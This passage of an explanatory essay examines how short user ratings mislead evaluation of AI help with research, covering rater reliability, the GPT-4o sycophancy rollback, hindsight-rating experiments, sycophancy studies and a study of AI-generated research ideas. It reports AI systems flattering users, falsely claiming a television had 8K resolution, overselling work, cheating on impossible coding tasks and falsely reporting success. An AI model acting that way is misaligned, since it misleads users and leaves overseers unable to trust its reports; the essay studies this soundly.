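# Evaluating AI help with open-ended research and planning: what short ratings miss and what other evidence shows

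## What a short rating measures and what it leaves out

Scientists, analysts and managers now ask AI systems for help with work that has no answer key, such as choosing a research question, planning a study, judging a proposal or arguing about a principle. Evaluating that help means finding out whether people do better with it than without it. The usual evidence is a quick judgement the user gives on reading the response, which is much weaker than a comparison of that kind.

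In a hypothetical case, a psychologist asks an AI system for a plan to study whether a nap after class helps students remember foreign vocabulary. The plan calls for sixty students, half of whom nap, and a vocabulary test a week later. The psychologist reads it for three minutes, finds it clear and complete, and clicks the thumbs-up button. Five months later, the test turns out to have been too easy. Nearly every student in both groups scored close to the top, so the study cannot show whether naps help, but the company's data still counts the plan as a success.

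### How companies collect and use short ratings

A short rating is a quick judgement of one AI response or conversation, made before anyone has acted on what the AI said. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models from human judgements, describes the common forms. A user may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, score a response from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two responses to the same request. Users may also rate how much better one response is than the other. On a five-point scale, 1 means that A is much better than B, 3 is a tie, and 5 means that B is much better. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. For training, they kept only which response won and dropped the strength of the preference.

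Training on such choices takes two steps. Developers first build a reward model, a second model that reads a request and a response and puts out a single number, and fit it to predict which responses people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers. The link between choices and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

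probability that a person prefers A = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. The reward is a single number that combines many influences on the rater's preference. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among these influences, along with the rater's culture and the interface they use.

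The public website Arena uses the same formula to rank finished models. Visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models, and the site calculates each model's rank from all the votes, adjusting for style.

Inside a product, the raters are ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that people leave on messages from Meta's chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, but the chatbot had enough traffic for the team to collect a million training examples, a tenth of them with hearts. The team then trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the hearts received in live use. A developer with such a model can hold back a version that is predicted to earn fewer hearts.

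### The case for them

Developers have good reasons to rely on these data. As Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, so people who could not draft a study plan can still rate one. A click takes a second, whereas Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate each short argument. At that pace, a thousand ratings take between 83 and 250 hours. Even quick judgements are expensive when a company has to hire the raters. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000.

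Han and colleagues also found that new users' first-day clicks were correlated with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of first-day messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. For the same increase in the share of messages with a thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. The analysis controlled for several measures of first-day use, but these are still correlations, and cheerful people may be more likely both to click hearts and to come back.

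A short rating also catches whatever anyone can see at a glance, such as an answer in the wrong language or a plan for a different study from the one the user described. For some requests, the user's first impression is all that matters. If someone asks for a birthday rhyme and laughs at it, the rhyme has succeeded. A first impression is often enough to judge companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, where the hearts in Meta's data clustered, but it is much less adequate for judging a study plan.

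### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and conceptual questions

How much a quick look can reveal depends on the task. In November 2024, Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, a blog about making AI systems do what people intend. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines the two as ends of a spectrum. Crisp tasks, such as writing a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment, have checkable success criteria on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

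*Benchmarking Real Work*, a post about testing AI systems, says a task can be fuzzy in at least two ways. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but success hard to verify. Both kinds of task are hard to grade, so they tend to be left out of standard tests, and high scores on those tests are weaker evidence of how well a system handles fuzzy work than one might hope.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone can define exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks they call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically wrong. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it on little evidence. Continued testing led them to abandon it, but only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887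 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

The nap plan raises a fairly crisp question, whether sixty students are enough to detect an effect of a given size, and a fuzzy one, whether the research is worth five months of work. The difficulty of the vocabulary test falls somewhere between. Nobody could verify it by reading the plan, but a trial run with ten students would probably have exposed the problem.

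Conceptual questions are harder still. Cooper and colleagues define them as questions that have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling them, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Most of philosophy qualifies, including ethics and free will. Whether a chemical causes cancer is not a conceptual question, because an experiment can bear on it. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. For example, what properties a voting system ought to have is conceptual, but logic can settle whether a particular set of those properties is consistent. Unlike the nap study, a conceptual question produces no result in month five. People can examine only the arguments, so how carefully they do so matters a great deal.

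### Usefulness as a difference

The usefulness of AI help is the expected outcome with the help minus the expected outcome without it:

usefulness = E(outcome with AI help) − E(outcome without AI help).

E stands for the expected value, the average over the ways things might go. The averaging is necessary because luck can make a good plan fail or a poor one succeed. The outcome is whatever the person cares about and can observe, such as a clear finding, hours of work or profit.

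Suppose psychologists who follow the AI system's plans get a clear answer from 40 studies in 100, but would have got one from 45 if they had planned alone. The system's usefulness, measured in clear answers, is then minus 5 percentage points, even if every plan earned a thumbs-up. If the system also saves three weeks of planning per study, its usefulness measured in time is positive, and someone has to decide how many weeks a clear answer is worth.

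A short rating comes before the outcome, so at best it is a forecast. It also doesn't compare the outcome with what would have happened without AI. The psychologist never sees the plan they would have written alone, so even the failure in month five does not settle whether the AI system did harm, since their own plan might have used the same easy test. Choosing between two responses only compares one AI response with another. Lambert points out that the winner is often just better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. A randomised trial estimates the difference AI makes on average by assigning people at random to work with or without it.

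Three minutes is also too short to check the work. To see the flaw in the nap plan, a reader would need to know how students usually score on such tests or try the test out. Readers are less likely to suspect the flaw when the work is well presented. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay, describes AI systems that oversell their work, fail to mention problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval makes this worse by concentrating errors where reviewers are least likely to find them.

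The result also depends on decisions the user hasn't yet made when rating the response. If the psychologist had shown the plan to a colleague who replaced the test with a harder one, the same response with the same thumbs-up would have led to a decent study. A user might also get a better idea from a flawed plan, or leave a sound one unread.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

A rating is reliable to the extent that other raters would produce the same result, and valid to the extent that it tracks what researchers want to measure, in this case usefulness. High reliability does not guarantee validity. If a panel ranked study plans by word count, its members would agree perfectly but learn almost nothing about which plans work. Low reliability, however, does limit validity. In the standard theory of test scores, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of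 the score's reliability, so a rating with a reliability of 0.2 can have a correlation of at most 0.45 with usefulness.

The simplest check on reliability is to count how often two raters agree, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each pick the better study plan in the same 100 pairs, and they agree on 70. Each picks the first plan half the time, so they would agree on about 50 by chance. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, which means their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

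The correction for chance can be large. Suppose instead that each rater approves 90 of 100 plans and they agree on 86. That looks better than 70, but two people who each approved 90% of plans at random would agree 82% of the time, so kappa is only 0.22. Researchers sometimes label ranges of kappa "fair" or "moderate", but the cut-offs are a matter of opinion, and the same raters can get a different kappa when the mix of good and bad plans changes.

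### Intraclass correlation and the effect of more raters

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variance in the scores (the average squared distance from the mean) that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or noise. If real differences between plans have a variance of 1 and each rater adds noise with a variance of 4, the intraclass correlation is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so four fifths of the variance in a single rater's scores is noise.

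Averaging helps, because independent errors partly cancel. With k raters the noise variance falls to 4/k. Four raters bring it down to 1, so that the reliability of their average is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and sixteen raters bring it down to 0.25, for a reliability of 0.8. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the general rule in 1910. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k comparable raters has reliability

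k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r = 0.2, this gives 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 for four raters and 3.2/4 = 0.8 for sixteen. Each additional rater adds less than the one before.

A published intraclass correlation means little unless readers know whether it describes a single rater or an average of several. In *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, where listeners judged the emotion in recorded speech, the figure was 0.751 for one listener and 0.99 for the average of many. A company that plans to rely on one person's judgement needs the single-rater figure.

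Reliability between raters can be measured as consistency or as absolute agreement. If one rater gives three plans 6, 7 and 8 and another gives them 4, 5 and 6, they are perfectly consistent about the order and the gaps but disagree about every score. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both. When the consistency figure is clearly higher, some raters are systematically harsher than others. The comparison can't reveal a bias that all the raters share.

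### Errors that all raters share

None of the statistics so far can detect a bias that all raters share, and adding raters does not remove it. In the invented example, plan B is one point more useful than plan A, but plan A is longer. Each rater's noise has a variance of 4. In one version of the example, the raters are indifferent to length, and in the other, every rater gives the longer plan two extra points. The chance that the better plan gets the higher average score in each version is as follows.

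| Number of raters | Better plan wins, no shared error | Better plan wins, shared error of two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 76% | 24% |
| 16 | 92% | 8% |

When raters share an error, adding more raters makes the wrong answer more certain, and the usual checks would not reveal the problem. If all raters prefer longer plans, their scores become more alike, and the intraclass correlation includes the resulting differences between plans as real differences. This makes the panel look more reliable. If length varies independently of usefulness and adds a variance of 1 to the scores, the single-rater correlation rises from 0.2 to 2/6, or 0.33.

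Such biases are common in practice. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to judge a response by its opening. Han and colleagues found that their heart-predicting model seemed poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Arena tells visitors that more votes make its leaderboard more reliable and representative. More votes do improve reliability by reducing random error, but they cannot remove a bias that voters share. The site's style adjustment can correct only for features that someone has measured. Researchers need evidence from outside the ratings, such as outcomes, to detect shared errors.

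### Regression to the mean

Noise causes another difficulty, regression to the mean, which occurs whenever two measurements correlate imperfectly. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) explains it with exams. A student with an extremely high midterm mark will, on average, get a less extreme mark in the final without having become less able, because part of the first mark was luck, which is unlikely to repeat.

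The size of the fall depends on reliability. Suppose study plans score 5 on average and one rater, with a reliability of 0.2, gives a plan 8. The best guess at the score the plan deserves is 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6. If the 8 were instead the average of sixteen raters, with a reliability of 0.8, the best guess would be 7.4. (Both figures assume the raters share no error.) Anyone who picks the top ten plans out of a hundred on one quick rating each should therefore expect them to disappoint later, even if they have no unusual flaws. Shiffrin and colleagues describe the same effect in auctions for drilling rights. The oil company Atlantic Richfield usually found less oil than it expected at the sites it won, because the winning bid tends to come from whoever has overestimated the most.

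Regression to the mean also works upwards from a low point, where it can be mistaken for a benefit. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* explains that patients tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so the next measurement will usually be milder even if the treatment does nothing. The same happens to patients on a placebo, which is why doctors compare the treated group with them rather than with its own starting point. Similarly, a person who asks an AI system for advice in the worst week of a project will probably be doing better a month later, whatever the advice was.

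## Models tuned to users' immediate approval

When raters share a bias, a company that trains on their ratings can build that bias into its model. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

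OpenAI explained what went wrong in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a brief first statement, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, covers the training and testing.

### What changed in the reward

In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards high-scoring responses, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

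The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory of users and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if nobody wants a model that flatters, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid response scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the candid response gets the higher total (0.64 to 0.58), but at 40% the flattering one does (0.66 to 0.58).

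OpenAI published neither the real weights nor a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. The company also suspects that memory made the problem worse in some conversations.

### Why the tests did not stop the launch

Before the launch, the company ran its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of these tests measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their clicks, choices between paired responses and usage with those of other users. The test users seemed to like the new model.

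Some of the expert testers, who spend long sessions with each new model, thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

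The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted the same kind of clicks that the training had rewarded. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on clicks will do well in such a test whether or not it helps anyone. The expert testers saw far fewer conversations, but they compared the model with the company's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy.

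This case doesn't show that testers' impressions should always outweigh the numbers. "Slightly off" is vague, and the company doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

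OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding launch tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial stage for volunteers. In its first post, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users find out how the advice worked, but someone who never learns that a plan was flawed can stay satisfied with it for years.

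### Ratings given after the consequences

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters see the consequences of advice before they judge it. An immediate rating is partly a forecast of how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence that forecast. Training on immediate ratings can therefore reward a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

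Their main task was shopping advice. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and wants to pay as little as possible. The shop has three options. The chatbot has the full list of features and prices, but the customer has to ask about them. The team scored the real benefit to the customer as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature;
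- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one example, a customer chose among three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper of these scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. The third cost $1,010, and the chatbot's information didn't specify its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the third television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

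A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers during training. It talked to the chatbots of two shops and chose the one with the better service. For immediate feedback, it made this choice as soon as the conversations ended. For hindsight feedback, it chose after making its purchase and learning whether the product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each advice task and used them to train small chatbots.

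In tests with simulated customers, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71, so on average these customers would have been better off buying nothing. When the same model was trained on hindsight ratings, average satisfaction was only 0.41, but the average benefit rose to 0.18. Experiments with restaurant and course recommendations showed the same pattern.

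The team then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one of two chatbots. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, read the chatbot's pre-generated answers, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, participants rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the team used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

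| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots, with the worse one slightly ahead. Liang and colleagues found that immediate ratings correlated with real benefit for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings. So the validity of a rating can depend on how the developer trained the model, and a rating that measures benefit well may stop doing so once a model has trained on it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target.

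### How far simulation can replace real consequences

Waiting for real outcomes would make training very slow. Psychologists would need five months to find out whether a study plan like the one for naps worked. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can provide much of the same benefit even when the simulation is imperfect. As long as the simulator predicts what happens without access to the chatbot's sales talk, exaggeration can't improve the predicted outcome of a purchase. When the team replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training, the benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

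They also worked out how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of the consequences. Suppose each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, and the reward at any step can vary by at most D. The consequences that the rater doesn't see can then change the comparison between two responses by at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight and 0.13 with forty. The formula accounts for consequences the rater doesn't see, but not for errors in the simulator's predictions.

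If a simulator mistakenly predicted that sixty students were always enough for a study, a model trained on its predictions would learn to recommend sixty students, even if it described the plan honestly. The shopping task largely avoids this problem because the outcome is already in a table, and the simulator only has to check whether the television has 8K resolution. To simulate the nap study, it would have to predict how students would score on the vocabulary test, which is much of what the psychologist wanted to find out. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query may not be enough for processes with several stages.

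Even in the shop, customers could not see every problem in hindsight. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, got the racks and saw no reason to complain, because they never learned about the $770 model. Similarly, people who follow a decent research plan rarely find out about a better one that the AI system left out.

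The team also checked whether the simulated customers behaved like real ones. In all ten scenarios tested, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority of thirty human judges, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few. Even if the true rate of agreement with the majority were 74%, all ten would match about one time in twenty.

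### What flattery does to ratings and later choices

Flattery is harder to detect in personal advice than in the shop, where a fact about the product eventually showed whether the advice was good. Personal advice often can't be checked that way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to a flattering chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, or to one that didn't flatter.

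People who talked to the flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, according to the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

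In two further experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. After a flattering response, participants were 28% less willing to make amends in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. Telling them that the response came from an AI system rather than a human made no significant difference.

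Participants only said what they would do, and the researchers didn't follow up to see who apologised. Nobody else judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no group that decided without advice, so the gap between the two chatbots could mean that one made people more stubborn, that the other made them more conciliatory, or both.

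Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without advice and got a more reassuring result. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest in shares or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

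The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. It still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Their choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without AI, and the chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22. Moving closer together isn't necessarily an improvement, but accuracy also rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. It probably narrowed because the chatbot supplied useful information along with the flattery, and users made some allowance for the flattery.

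The more flattering chatbot raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Participants also rated it slightly less useful than the ordinary one. In this case the short ratings pointed in the right direction, which suggests that users don't always reward more flattery.

A newer experiment suggests how both results could be true. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model: an "objective" version with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, the ordinary version, a mildly flattering one and a strongly flattering one. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly flattering version 9%. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their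 emails. Participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but their ratings of those three didn't differ significantly.

Together, the experiments suggest that ratings rise with flattery up to roughly the level of today's ordinary models, then level off or dip. This reading is tentative because Cheng and colleagues compared that level with less flattery, Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with more, and the studies used different tasks. If it is right, developers who rely on ratings have little reason to make their models more flattering, but would get lower ratings if they made them less so.

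Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how good the final emails were or in how often people changed their opinions. With about fifty people per version in each study, they could have missed a modest effect. An email about noisy neighbours also leaves little room for an assistant's accuracy to improve the result.

Some effects may take longer than one conversation to appear. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot in twelve sessions. People with a flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful than those with a neutral one, and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also reported being less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot (5.51 against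 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the time they spent with other people didn't change. In a separate test, 55% of 500 people chose to continue with the flattering chatbot rather than a neutral or a challenging one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Flattery is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about errors that reviewers miss even when they look. Their paper concerns AI agents that do research on whether the next generation of AI is safe, with people reviewing the work. They assume that the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

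1. Safety research includes fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
2. Training for reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.
3. Different pieces of AI research tend to share errors, because the agents share weights, training data and reward models.
4. Reviewers who treat these pieces as independent evidence become too confident in the overall conclusion.
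5. They may discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

The claim about human judgement is based on examples from the history of science, such as the belief in the aether. These show that whole fields can be wrong for a long time, but not how often reviewers of AI safety research are wrong.

The claim about training rests mostly on argument, but a hypothetical example illustrates it. Suppose a body of AI research contains 100 errors that reviewers would catch and 100 that they would miss. If training removes 90 of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, the total falls from 200 to 110. That is a 45% reduction, but reviewers would see a 90% reduction. They would also miss 91% of the remaining errors, up from half before training.

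Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already produce work that looks better than it is. In these tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers could count these failures only because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't show how common undetectable errors are. The shopping experiment is closer to the mechanism in the argument. Customers couldn't see the products' features, and training on their approval made false claims about those features more common, because a false claim pleased customers more than an honest answer.

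If ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Reviewers can spot some links between papers, such as a shared technique. Others are hard to find, since a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how strongly the errors of real AI agents are correlated, and human researchers share assumptions too.

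The best reply is that people usually discover hidden errors when they act on the work. Science has advanced despite many bad judgements because later experiments exposed them. Ordinary use revealed GPT-4o's flattery within days of its launch, which the company's tests had failed to prevent. Bowkis and colleagues accept this reply for most fields, though they think such correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. They make an exception for the safety of very powerful AI, where acting on a wrong assessment could cause a catastrophe before anyone could correct it. For an ordinary study plan, their argument therefore supports the milder conclusion that the researcher will miss some flaws when approving the plan and lose time by finding them later.

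Another reply is that models could learn good habits on tasks with visible outcomes and carry them over to tasks without them. There is some evidence for this. After training only on shopping advice, the hindsight chatbot of Liang and colleagues averaged 50% on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 44% before training and 43% after training on immediate ratings. But those tests have answer keys, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly check whether the habits carried over to a task that nobody can grade reliably.

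Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones, for example by having two AI systems debate and asking a person to judge one disputed step. Some of the smaller judgements would still be fuzzy, and someone would have to combine them without treating judgements that share an error as independent evidence. To test such methods, Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts tasks that an expert can grade, or using finished research projects whose results came out too late to be in the AI system's training data.

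## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, computer scientists at Stanford University, ran two studies to test how well expert reviewers judge research ideas before anyone carries them out. In the first, reviewers rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In the second, other experts spent about a hundred hours carrying out each idea, after which reviewers no longer rated the AI system's ideas higher.

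### Writing and rating the ideas

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine wrote ideas, 79 reviewed them, and 24 did both. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions rather than the model itself. Such projects need little hardware, so other people could carry them out later.

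Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving answers to maths problems, and had ten days to submit an idea. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on it and earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. An AI system produced an idea on the same topic for every human idea, so that neither group would have the advantage of more exciting topics.

The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. It retrieved up to 120 papers on a topic, generated 4,000 short ideas and removed the near-duplicates. Claude then judged the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds, and the proposals with the most wins went to the reviewers. A third group contained 49 AI ideas that Si had picked by hand from the same pool, only 17 of which were also among Claude's choices.

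All the proposals followed the same template, from a problem statement to a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model then rewrote them in the same style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones.

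The reviewers wrote 298 reviews, spending 32 minutes on each, and scored the ideas from 1 to 10. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was significant whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas also scored higher on excitement (5.19 against 4.55), but that difference was not significant in every analysis. They scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), which could be chance. Overall scores were close, averaging 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, while the AI ideas Si picked by hand averaged 5.34.

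The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked the idea they submitted in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Novelty is also hard to judge from a proposal, because the reviewer has to know what already exists. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look specifically for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased earlier work or borrowed significantly from it without credit.

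Reviewers in the Stanford study hardly agreed. The team randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's ratings to find the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked how often the other half agreed on which ideas were high and which were low. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, agreed 72% of the time.

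The spread of the scores also shows that they carried very little information about which individual ideas were better. Single overall scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the scores had been pure noise, averaging the two or three reviews of each idea would have reduced this to about 1.19, and the actual figure was about 1.25. An average over 49 ideas can still show a difference between groups.

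### A hundred hours per idea

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 66 researchers, of whom 43 finished. Each researcher named their preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea from those topics, without being told whether a person or an AI system had written it. Those who finished carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Participants had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe them in a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust the experiments but not the method.

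Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source. Each project got four or five reviews, and each review took about 52 minutes. ICLR published *The Ideation-Execution Gap* in 2026.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
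| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 0.004 |

(Before execution, "effectiveness" meant how well reviewers expected the method to work.)

The AI ideas' scores fell by between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure. The human ideas' overall score fell by 0.6 points, and their other scores barely changed. In overall score, the AI ideas went from 0.79 points ahead of the human ideas to 0.56 points behind. Even a 4 on the reviewers' scale meant rejection by a major conference, so the average project in either group was well short of publishable.

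The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, but the AI ideas' final deficit is not statistically significant on any of them. Treating every review as a separate data point makes the deficit significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but this overstates the evidence because reviews of the same paper are not independent. The team preregistered the hypothesis that the final scores would differ and could not confirm it. The study gives good evidence that the AI ideas' early lead was illusory, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

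Early scores also failed to predict which projects would do well within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement among AI ideas it was −0.32, so the proposals reviewers found most exciting tended to be rated less exciting than the others after execution. With 24 AI ideas, a correlation of that size can easily be chance. The sample is also too small to rule out a modest positive relationship, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall-score correlation among AI ideas runs from roughly −0.48 to 0.32.

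### One idea from proposal to result

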